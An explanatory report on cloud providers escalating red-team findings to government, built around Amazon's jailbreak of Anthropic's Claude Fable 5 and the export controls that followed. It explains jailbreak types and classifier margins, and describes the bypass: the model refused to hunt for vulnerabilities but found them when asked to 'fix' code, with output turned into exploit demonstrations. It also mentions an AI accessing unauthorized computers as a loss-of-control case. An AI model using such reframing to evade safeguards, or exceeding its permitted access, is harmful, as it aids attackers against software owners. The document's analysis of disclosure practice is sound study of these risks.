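# Should a cloud provider report red-team findings about another company's AI model to government officials?

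## What is a cloud provider's red team, and what can it find in another company's model?

Cloud providers rent out computing power and storage. The largest, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also sell access to AI models that other companies built. For example, a bank that wants to use Claude, a family of models from the US company Anthropic, can buy access from Anthropic directly or through its existing cloud account. In the second case, the cloud provider is an intermediary between the bank and Anthropic, the developer, which made the model and controls its safeguards. Cloud providers also employ people to attack AI models to see what goes wrong.

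Sometimes those testers get a model to help with something its developer wanted it to refuse. The provider then has to decide whom to tell. Telling the developer is the obvious first step, but telling government officials is more contentious. This became clear in June 2026, when a report by Amazon researchers on Anthropic's new model Claude Fable 5 reached the US government. The government put the model under export controls, and Anthropic shut it off worldwide for about 18 days. What a provider should do with a finding depends partly on what it can see and change in the other company's model, and partly on the kind of finding.

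### Who runs the model

Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs the models offered on Amazon Bedrock, its model marketplace. According to *Data protection*, a page of the Bedrock documentation, the developer delivers its model and AWS copies the software into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates, one per developer in each region. The developer has no access to those accounts, so it cannot see the logs, the customers' prompts or the model's answers. AWS does not say on that page whether its own testers may examine the copied software.

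Microsoft Foundry works differently, at least for Claude. Microsoft hosts, sells and evaluates some models itself, but Claude belongs to a much larger group from partners, who typically validate their own models. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic runs Claude for Foundry customers on either Microsoft's infrastructure or its own. Only some of the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models are available on Microsoft's infrastructure, so Fable 5 evidently runs on Anthropic's. Microsoft handles customers' accounts, logins and billing.

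Google Cloud sells Claude both as a service that Google manages and as one that Anthropic manages. Amazon also has a second route, Claude Platform on AWS, which AWS says Anthropic operates. Amazon therefore may or may not run a model that is "available on Amazon's cloud."

The developer remains responsible for the safeguards that come with its model, even when a cloud provider runs the model. The provider can add its own filter. Google, for example, screens the images in requests to Claude for child sexual abuse material, and Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes this filter as separate from the ones Anthropic ships with its models. But repairing a weakness in the developer's filter is the developer's job, and Anthropic trained the replacement filter after the Amazon report.

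### What the provider can see

A provider that runs a model can watch how customers use it, but how much it watches varies by model. On Bedrock, AWS stores no prompts or answers for Claude Opus 4.8, whatever setting the customer picks. For Fable 5 and its successors 5.1 and 5.2, AWS's *Data retention* says that AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days, that its staff may review them, and that Anthropic does not receive them. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* adds that human reviewers look at traffic that an automated system has flagged, and that some large customers can be exempt from storage until the end of 2026.

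These terms are newer than the Fable 5 episode. At launch on 9 June 2026, AWS required customers to agree to share their data with Anthropic and told them the data would leave AWS's security boundary. Securosis, a security research firm, objected that Bedrock's whole value had been its neutrality between customers and developers. It also noticed that Anthropic said instead that the retained data stayed inside the customer's AWS environment.

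Google logs all prompts and answers for up to 30 days for models it designates "Advanced AI", which include every version of Claude Fable and several of OpenAI's GPT models. According to Google Cloud's abuse monitoring documentation, both Google and the models' developers run automated tools over those logs. Fable 5 customers must also agree to share their data with Anthropic. On Foundry, Anthropic itself reviews the content its safety systems flag.

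The first company to notice an attacker using Fable 5 could therefore be Amazon on Bedrock, Anthropic on Foundry, and either Google or Anthropic on Google Cloud. A customer's misuse leaves traces in at least one company's logs, but someone has to search deliberately for a weakness that no customer has exploited yet, because the logs contain no trace of it.

### Red-teaming

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave, as an attacker would. The practice came to AI from cybersecurity. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's AI red team, describes the work as emulating real-world attacks against whole systems, which goes beyond scoring a model on a fixed set of test questions. Such a system includes the model, the filters around it, and the software it can operate, and an attacker will use whichever part is weakest.

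A red team can find problems in another company's model without the developer's permission to look inside it, by typing requests and studying the answers as any customer can. Sometimes the red team and the developer cooperate. HKU SPACE's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* reproduces what appears to be an AWS statement, in which the company says its AI red team worked with Anthropic to improve Fable's protections.

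The term "red-teaming" covers many different activities. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed recent cases and the research literature and found serious disagreement about what AI red-teaming involves and what it can do for regulation. They thought red-teaming was useful as a broad idea, but argued that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". Anyone who receives a report saying "our red team broke the model" can conclude very little from it until the team explains what it tried, what access it had, and what resulted.

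A provider can act on its red-team results without involving a government, as Microsoft did with Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. According to *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025), Microsoft put the model into a private preview for selected customers in August 2025 instead of launching it in full, after red-team reports of "ugly" safety findings. Microsoft then warned customers in its catalogue entry, *Grok 4* (2025), that its evaluators had found the model "less aligned" than other models Microsoft sold directly, with lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks.

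Microsoft went further with a later version, Grok 4.20. On its sales page, *grok-4-20-reasoning*, Microsoft reports that its evaluators found the model less safe than the others it had tested and sold, with a higher risk of harmful content and successful jailbreaks. Microsoft still sells the model, but it requires customers to use a safety instruction and Microsoft's own content filter, and warns that these will probably not remove all the risks. Both Grok models are in the group that Microsoft evaluates and sells itself. Partners normally validate models like Claude on Foundry, so customers have less reason to assume that Microsoft has run the same tests on Claude.

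### Jailbreaks, and why a bypass may reach nothing harmful

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks little beyond one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviours with the same technique, so an attacker doesn't need a new one for each request.

Finding a jailbreak is not remarkable in itself. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that all models are vulnerable in principle, because a model learns from examples where to refuse and no set of examples defines that boundary perfectly. Good defences still make a large difference. He cites an Anthropic result from January 2026 in which testers found narrower jailbreaks but no universal one in over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. Anthropic concedes that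 making any model fully resistant is probably impossible.

Safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they score as dangerous, are among the main defences. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published as the company brought the model back, describes in some detail how it sets them. Some requests are plainly harmless and some are plainly harmful, such as a request to build a chain of software exploits, but a good deal of ordinary security work falls in between. A programmer who asks for help finding weaknesses in a piece of code may want to repair it, while an attacker might send the same words with someone else's code attached, and the classifier has to score each request using only the information it receives.

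Any classifier will sometimes get this wrong. If Anthropic blocked only harmful requests, every request the classifier wrongly allowed would be harmful. Anthropic therefore also blocks a band of requests that it knows are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. A request that narrowly slips past the classifier is then most likely in this margin, where answering it does no damage. The margin also causes the model to turn away people with legitimate questions, and Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any previous launch.

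A red-team tester may beat a safeguard, getting the model to answer a request it should have blocked, and still obtain only material from the safeguard's margin. Anthropic calls these jailbreaks minor and distinguishes them from narrow ones, which reach a specific harmful behaviour, and from universal ones. It classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported up to 30 June 2026 as minor.

Anthropic classified these attacks on its own product and had an obvious interest in the result. It is easier to believe that a wide margin exists than that Anthropic placed any one bypass correctly. *Claude Fable 5*, AWS's Bedrock documentation for the model, tells customers to expect refusal rates "materially higher" than on earlier Claude models, which is what a wide margin would produce. But a high refusal rate can't establish that a particular answer was harmless. Someone has to check the answer for capability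 gain, meaning what the jailbreak lets a user do that other available tools don't.

### Four kinds of finding

People tend to use "safety finding" for several different discoveries, and the differences matter because different people can act on them.

A dangerous capability is something the model can do that would cause serious harm if misused, whether or not any safeguard has failed. For example, Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. Because the same skill is valuable to defenders, the developer has to decide who gets access and under what protections, rather than patch a flaw. Anthropic chose to give Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work.

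Red teams mostly report a different kind of finding, a safeguard that can be bypassed. According to CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. Such a bypass doesn't mean that anyone has been harmed. The developer needs to know how it works to fix it, and until then as few other people as possible should know. How urgent the fix is depends on what the safeguard blocks. The Amazon report on Fable 5 described a bypass, and much of the argument that followed was about whether the bypass also gave access to a dangerous capability.

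Misuse in progress means that a real user is doing something harmful now. The provider may well be better placed than the developer to respond, because it can cut off the account. Both AWS and Google reserve the right to suspend customers. In the clearest existing example, Bedrock's automated checks detect apparent child sexual abuse material, and AWS may then block the request, review the image, and report it to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children or another authority. Such a report concerns a person's conduct and needn't imply that the model is defective, and withdrawing the model from everyone else would be an odd response.

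The last two kinds of finding are breaches and losses of control. In a breach, an outsider gets into systems or takes data without permission. If an intruder broke into one of the accounts where AWS keeps its copy of a developer's model and stole the copy, Amazon would be the victim as well as the finder. Retraining a classifier would not help, because the thief could run the model without it. In a loss of control, an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set, for instance by accessing unauthorized computers during a test. In both cases, the first task is to contain the problem, and the owners of any other affected systems need to know quickly.

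An incident can move between these categories. A bypass becomes misuse once an attacker uses it, and it is more than a bypass if it gives the attacker something they could get nowhere else. If a report doesn't specify which of these the red team observed, the recipient has to guess and may well assume the most alarming one.

### The provider's other roles

So far the provider has appeared as a host with a security team. It usually has other relationships with the same developer:

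- It may be a customer. Anthropic counts Amazon, Microsoft and Google among its partners in Project Glasswing, the programme through which trusted organisations use Mythos 5 for defensive security.
- It may be an investor, as Amazon and Google are in Anthropic.
- It may be a competitor. Google sells its own Gemini models on the platform where it sells Claude, and Microsoft's catalogue includes models that Microsoft trained.
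- It may be a government contractor. Google Cloud advertises Claude on its platform for government work, among other regulated uses.

When a cloud provider reports a flaw in another company's model to a government official, that company may be both its supplier and its rival, and the government may be its customer. The official therefore has a reason to want the evidence as well as the provider's word, even though the finding may be true.

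### Coordinated disclosure

Security researchers' standard practice for flaws in other people's products is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder (the person or company that discovered the flaw) tells the maker privately first and publishes only after a fix or a deadline. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on a reporting system for AI flaws, traces the practice through three decades of cybersecurity and singles out the guidance of the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. The practice fits AI imperfectly because existing arrangements lack precedents for many flaws specific to machine learning, and coordination becomes harder when one flaw affects several companies' systems at once, as a jailbreak that works on rival models would. In its simplest form, the practice involves a finder, a maker and eventually the public. Taking the finding beyond the developer to government officials,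 called escalation here, is a separate decision.

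## What happened when Amazon told US officials about Claude Fable 5?

Amazon told Anthropic about its finding and then told the US government, which acted within about a day. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on Thursday 11 June 2026, and by Friday night Anthropic had cut off every customer's access to Fable 5. Anthropic's published statements establish most of the main dates. What people said on the calls is much less certain, because most accounts come from unnamed people close to Amazon, Anthropic or the administration, each of which had reasons to prefer its own version.

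### Bad relations before the release

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, accused Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning that it was spreading fear to win rules that suited it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the contract dispute with the Pentagon that followed. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted the contract to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When they failed to agree, the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". No US business had received that label before, and it kept Anthropic's models out of the military and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon.

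Anthropic sued 17 federal agencies and the Executive Office of the President, claiming that the government was punishing it for keeping the two restrictions, The Decoder reported. Lawfare found no apparent statutory basis for the government-wide order. By then the Treasury, which Jassy would later call, had announced that it was ending its use of Anthropic's products.

Relations improved in April 2026, when Anthropic worked with national security agencies on the release of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model with the same kind of hacking ability as Mythos 5. Twelve US companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, got it first through Project Glasswing, and about 40 more US software companies followed. Anthropic then gave the government a list of 111 more organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved the list.

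According to a Washington Post story summarised in Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*, Anthropic then disclosed that roughly 50 additional organisations already had access. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration believed had ties to China, and Anthropic revoked its access. Other outlets identified the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

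Axios' *They screwed us* reports that the White House says it threatened Anthropic with export controls at this point. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company withdrew the access without any such threat. The Post reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

If that is right, one agency in the administration already wanted the eventual measure before Amazon reported its finding. Gizmodo concluded that the directive was "locked and loaded" and that Amazon supplied the last straw. That goes a little further than the evidence, since an agency can push for a measure without getting it. Gizmodo also noted that the Post's sources were anonymous and that the paper's owner, Jeff Bezos, is Amazon's executive chairman. An account in which the government was about to act anyway makes Amazon's part look smaller. But the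 White House's claim that it had threatened controls earlier, which Axios reported separately, supports the general picture.

On 2 June the president signed an executive order on testing the most advanced models before release. The order made participation voluntary for companies and explicitly barred mandatory government licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). But ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence.

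### The release and Amazon's tests

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published three days later, says the company had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations. Anthropic had also warned at launch that people would find some jailbreaks.

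It is unclear whether the government had agreed to the release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified officials several times and heard no objection. Anthropic later went further and said it had explicit approval. Officials remembered the preparations differently. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites multiple sources who said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for the new executive order. Officials later complained that the company had failed to "honor" the order. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because a company can get approval for a launch and still disappoint officials in how it handles the first problem afterwards.

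Amazon's researchers were testing Fable 5 within days. They found a way to bypass its safeguards and get information that someone could use in a cyberattack. Herrera and Nolan say that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic.

### The calls on 11 June

Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy already had a call with White House officials scheduled for that Thursday on an unrelated subject. When he brought up the vulnerability, the officials encouraged him to raise it directly with Bessent. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos, largely because officials feared that attackers might use such a model against the financial system.

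Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He described the jailbreak and, according to the two sources, also said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the most advanced models, including those from other companies. The government then acted against only one company. An administration official told Axios that other models had not reached Mythos's level of capability, so the government did not see them as the same kind of threat.

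Axios reported that at least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, but it did not name them or describe what they said. FOX Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

Six companies independently breaking the safeguards would be much stronger evidence than one company's finding and five phone calls expressing concern. On 12 June, Anthropic believed that officials had received one potential jailbreak. Without the companies' names or results, the cautious reading is Axios's account that they called.

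Sy and Hudgins reported for PBS NewsHour that the president agreed with the concern before his team imposed the restrictions. They say Jassy approached officials on Friday, but according to the more detailed accounts, it was Thursday.

### Friday 12 June

The parties agree about Friday evening and disagree about Friday morning.

| Time (US Eastern) | What happened | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Early Friday | Officials talk to Anthropic for hours, trying to get it to withdraw the model | An administration official, to Axios |
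| 1 p.m. | The government calls and gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models | An Anthropic source, to Axios |
| 5:21 p.m. | The export control directive arrives | Anthropic, in its statement |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access | Axios |

The 90-minute deadline, counted from 1 p.m., passed at 2:30 p.m., almost three hours before the letter came. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent part of the afternoon on the phone with senior officials. He argued that the bypass was narrow, and his colleagues added that it was simple and that other models could do the same. Officials maintained that it unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. According to a Politico report cited in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), Bessent told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision.

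The dispute extended to Amodei's whereabouts. An official told FOX Business that Anthropic had claimed he was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. A source close to Anthropic said there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

The letter came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs export controls. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the first report of the letter, Anthropic would need a licence to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to anyone outside the United States or any foreign national inside it. Breaking the rule could bring civil and criminal penalties.

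Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics about the national security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. It complied but objected to recalling a widely used model over a narrow jailbreak, arguing that this standard would stop nearly all new releases if applied across the industry. The company did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a process set out in statute, with clear rules and technical evidence.

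Officials gave different accounts of what would end the restrictions. On Friday an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. On Saturday Sacks wrote that the administration wanted to lift the control once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. Anthropic could work on the jailbreak, but it could do very little about the government's systems.

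### Why a ban on foreign nationals shut out everyone

The directive did not bar US citizens from using the models. They lost access anyway because export law also restricts access by foreigners inside the country, and Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreigners.

Under the "deemed export" rule in US export controls, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even if that person is in the United States. Anthropic therefore could not comply by blocking foreign internet addresses. It already blocked access from countries the US regards as adversaries, but a location check does not show a user's citizenship, so it cannot distinguish a Canadian engineer in Seattle from her American colleague. The rule also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

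Anthropic would have needed to check each user's nationality before answering. In its 30 June account, the company said that it had no reliable way to do this in real time and that the order took effect immediately. So it turned both models off.

Business customers made the problem harder. Many use Claude only through their own software, which sends requests to the model through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to look for foreign employees and contractors who might be using the models indirectly through such tools. One corporate account can serve thousands of people, so knowing that the customer is an American company doesn't establish who is using the model. A cloud provider reselling Fable 5 faced the same difficulty from one step further away.

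Formally, the government barred foreign nationals from the models, and Anthropic decided to disable them for everyone. But according to the government's own source, it had started the afternoon by asking for both models to be removed. The directive led to that result within hours.

### Doubts about the legal basis

Just Security noted that the government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Bloomberg News, however, obtained a copy of the letter. Just Security thought the most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control exports of sensitive technology.

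Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group that studies law and AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". His first doubt was about what Anthropic exports. An exporter ordinarily ships a machine or hands over a design, but a Fable user receives neither. The model stays in a data centre, and the user exchanges text with it. Bullock said that these authorities were not designed for publicly accessible AI systems of this kind. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) similarly reports that Lutnick had extended laws on transferring technology to cover merely using it.

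The second doubt is about free speech. US courts have sometimes treated published computer code as protected speech under the First Amendment, and a challenger could argue that the same protection limits what the government may do here.

Lawfare was less sceptical. It saw "at least a facially plausible legal framework" for the order, unlike the supply-chain designation, which it considered legally dubious. This is a modest endorsement, because a facially plausible claim can still lose in court, but it shows that specialists disagreed about the order.

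Officials publicly defended the order as necessary. Sacks said the administration had acted reluctantly, and a White House official told Axios that "our hands were tied". Neither addressed Bullock's question of whether the law applies to a model that users only query remotely. The White House did not respond to Herrera and Nolan's request for comment.

At least one customer challenged the order in court. Legion LegalTech, a start-up that makes AI tools for legal work, argued that it had a contractual right to use the models, according to TechRadar's *Way out of line*.

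The order was also hard to reconcile with the president's own ban on mandatory licensing. One person familiar with the matter told Axios it was a "de-facto licensing regime." The administration official who distinguished Mythos from other models gave that description some support, adding that any future model at Mythos's level would have to go through the administration.

### The talks and the return

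Amodei spent the weekend calling officials, and by Sunday senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington. The Commerce Department planned to meet three of them on Monday 15 June, and Anthropic also had meetings scheduled with the CIA and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios.

According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. They also wanted Anthropic to change its attitude. Anthropic had publicly dismissed the Amazon report and shown it to an outside security expert, Katie Moussouris, who said that the government had overreacted. Axios reported that people in the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat". A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that, if perfect safeguards were impossible, it might be enough for officials to stop feeling dismissed.

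By Tuesday 16 June the two sides had reached an impasse. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon stepped back from the negotiations after raising the matter, but Anthropic says Amazon helped review the report and its evidence over the following two weeks.

Dozens of researchers and technology workers signed an open letter saying that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. Nolan reported that several European politicians saw the shutdown as proof that Europe depended too heavily on American companies. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 before the shutdown. Anthropic had designed the model for general use, and customers had evidently started relying on it within three days.

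On Thursday 18 June, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal, and an Anthropic executive in Seoul told reporters that he expected the models back "in the coming days". Herrera and Nolan wrote that evening that the models were still offline, with no clear route back, so the web pages that give 18 June as the date of the return are wrong.

The government first eased the controls on 26 June, and only for Mythos 5. It let Anthropic restore that model to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick confirmed this on X, writing that the government had been working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

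Fable 5 returned on 1 July, about 18 days after it became unavailable. Anthropic restored it on its own services first and promised access through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible. Many foreign Glasswing partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 when Anthropic announced the return.

By then Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier to block the technique in the Amazon report. CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, had tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to future models and quicker notice of serious jailbreaks. The outcome looks more like the one Sacks had described, in which Anthropic fixed the problem and got its model back, than the one in which the restrictions lasted until the government had secured its own systems.

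The episode also appears in the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering, which became public in October 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that the document contains more than 90 pages of risk factors. These include the June restrictions and the president's February order telling agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Anthropic warned investors that the government could do something similar again, and that such measures could damage its reputation however they ended.

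### Did Amazon volunteer the finding?

In accounts from Sacks and Axios, Amazon took the initiative. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government "came forward" with the jailbreak, and Axios reported that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report.

A person familiar with Amazon's discussions gave Politico a different account, saying the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. An Amazon spokesperson said that it was "not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" but declined to discuss details. This suggests that the government asked Amazon about the model but doesn't confirm it.

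The two people who spoke to Herrera and Nolan gave an account in between. They said Jassy raised the subject himself on a call about something else, and officials then sent him to Bessent. These accounts could all be true. Officials might have asked Amazon in general terms what it thought of Fable 5, and Jassy might have mentioned the jailbreak when he next spoke to them. But nobody has said which official asked, or when. Nolan also found it unclear whether Amazon ran its tests at the White House's request or on its own initiative.

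Jassy's mention of the jailbreak on the Thursday call is the best-supported part of the story, because the account comes from people close to Amazon and makes the company look more active in raising the issue than its public statement does. It is unclear how much of the result he foresaw. Herrera and Nolan thought he almost certainly knew about the tension between Anthropic and the administration, but they were unsure whether he expected export controls.

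### How long did Anthropic have the report?

According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon told Anthropic "promptly" and before Jassy's call. No one has given a date or time, and Fortune (2026) reported on 15 June that it was unclear when Amazon first made contact.

If Amazon's researchers found the bypass after the public release on 9 June, as Herrera and Nolan describe, Anthropic could have had the findings for about two days at most when Jassy spoke to Bessent on 11 June. It may have had them for only a few hours, since Amazon would have needed some of that time to run its tests and write them up. Amazon could have notified Anthropic earlier only if it had found the same flaw while testing a version before release, and none of the accounts describes that.

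In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said that it had reviewed a report which it "believed" was the basis of the directive. So it had Amazon's work by Friday night but was still inferring that this work had alarmed the government. Whatever Amazon had told Anthropic, neither Amazon nor the administration had made the connection clear.

### Did Anthropic refuse to act?

According to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and "Dario refused" (The Next Web, *Amazon’s CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, 2026). Other officials agree with him, and one accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in comments to FOX Business. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's initial position was that this was "not a real issue" and that the company would do nothing.

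A source close to Anthropic denied this, telling FOX Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take the model down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

Sacks was no longer the AI czar when he wrote his post, although he advised the president as co-chair of a science and technology council. In the text reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he introduced the account as what he believed to be true after conversations with people "inside and outside government". He was relaying what others told him, so he does not count as a separate witness alongside the officials he may have been talking to. Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* also describes Anthropic as "brushing off" the concerns, but gives no source.

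The disagreement is partly about what counts as refusing. Anthropic declined to withdraw Fable 5 when officials asked, keeping it running past the 90-minute deadline and until the directive arrived, and argued throughout that the jailbreak was minor. The evidence that it refused to fix the flaw is weaker. A fix required training a new classifier, which no company could promise to finish in an afternoon, and Anthropic eventually built one.

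How much time Anthropic had on Friday matters. If officials spent hours that morning explaining the problem, Anthropic had a chance to offer something short of withdrawal, such as a temporary pause. One source close to the government's thinking told Axios that a pause would have prevented the whole affair. If officials first made contact at 1 p.m., with a deadline and no details, Anthropic had to choose between pulling its main product on an official's word and asking for evidence. Phone records would show which account of the morning is right, but neither side has released any.

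### Suspected Chinese access and the Pentagon quarrel

In a 13 June Semafor article, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) reported that the administration had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, citing one person familiar with the matter. He wrote that it was unclear which organisation was involved, how it had gained access and how the White House knew.

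The claim changed as other outlets repeated it. Nolan, summarizing it for Fortune the next day, wrote that the group had used the jailbreak Amazon discovered. Albergotti's article, as updated on the evening of 13 June, describes access to Mythos but doesn't connect it to Amazon's technique. If a hostile group had already been exploiting the flaw Amazon found, the government would have had a much better reason to hurry.

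After the Post's story appeared, Gizmodo suggested that the "China-linked group" was the South Korean telecommunications company on the Glasswing list. Anthropic itself had given that company access, so the company would not have needed a jailbreak. This explanation fits the known facts better, though nobody in government has confirmed it on the record. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House never raised Chinese access during the conversations about Fable.

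Officials also deny that the Pentagon quarrel played any part in the order. Sacks said people who connected the two were wrong, and a White House official told Axios they were completely unrelated. Amrith Ramkumar, who covered the story for the Wall Street Journal, told Sy and Hudgins that many people were still asking whether the order was about Anthropic or about all the most advanced US models. Dean Ball, an AI policy specialist who had briefly worked for the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic in particular or an extreme form of national security caution.

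The scope of the directive suggests that officials were worried about more than Amazon's finding. Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but the order also covered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and was available only to approved partners. Officials may have wanted to control both versions of the same underlying model. But the obvious security question for Mythos 5 was who the partners were, and the administration had been arguing with Anthropic about that for weeks before Jassy called.

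## How serious was the finding, and how can severity be measured?

Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but weaker models could apparently produce everything the researchers got from Fable 5. The comparison with weaker models rests mostly on Anthropic's own tests, and nobody has published a test of how well the same technique would work on harder problems. Amazon has not released its report, so outsiders depend on descriptions of it by Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, the security expert Anthropic asked to read it.

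### What Amazon's researchers showed

Moussouris runs Luta Security, which helps organisations handle reports of flaws in their products. She described the paper in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws, as well as new code in which they had planted flaws. The model refused a direct request to look for security problems, but it repaired the code when asked to do that instead. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

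A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) points out that an attacker could therefore use the same process to find weaknesses in someone else's software. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner (*Amazon researchers use Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026) that someone could also turn the scripts into proof-of-concept code, which shows that a flaw can be exploited. She added that the paper discussed no new flaws in real software.

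Anthropic described the exploit slightly differently on 30 June, saying that in one case Fable 5 itself produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. The two descriptions may refer to the same episode, but they differ on how much of the work was done by the model and how much by the researchers. A finished demonstration helps an attacker more than one that an expert still has to assemble.

Even a finished demonstration is far from an attack. Defenders also write demonstrations to prove that a flaw needs repair. An attacker would still have to find a system running the vulnerable software, get past its other defences and do something useful once inside. Mythos became notable because it could find several flaws and chain them together by itself. Kahn observed that the Amazon technique, as Moussouris described it, did not unlock that ability.

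FOX Business claimed that the workaround unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. This claim may come partly from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 sharing one underlying model. Any answer that gets past Fable's safeguards therefore comes from "the Mythos model", even if a much weaker model could have given it. Moussouris agreed that the researchers were trying to get the underlying model to find vulnerabilities, but that doesn't show how much of the model's ability they reached.

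### Anthropic's two accounts

Anthropic's first description of the finding was milder than its second. On 12 June, Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique identified "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". It said that other public models could find them without any bypass. It described the technique as asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and did not mention an exploit.

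The 30 June account added the exploit demonstration. Anthropic also stopped calling the flaws themselves minor, although it put the jailbreak in its "minor" category and called the model's behaviour a borderline case for the safeguards.

The omission may be innocent, since Anthropic published its first statement on the evening the directive arrived and promised more details. But Moussouris had read the paper Anthropic gave her and was already talking to reporters about proof-of-concept code on 13 June, so the company probably knew about this part of the work when it wrote the statement. The exploit was the part most likely to worry an official, yet anyone relying on the statement would have thought the model had only found and repaired bugs.

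### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic's main argument is that the exploit doesn't matter much either, because other models can write it. The company gave other models the same problems and reported these results:

| Model | Found the same flaws | Produced the same exploit demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2.7 (Moonshot AI, China) | Yes | Yes |
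| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Not stated | Yes |

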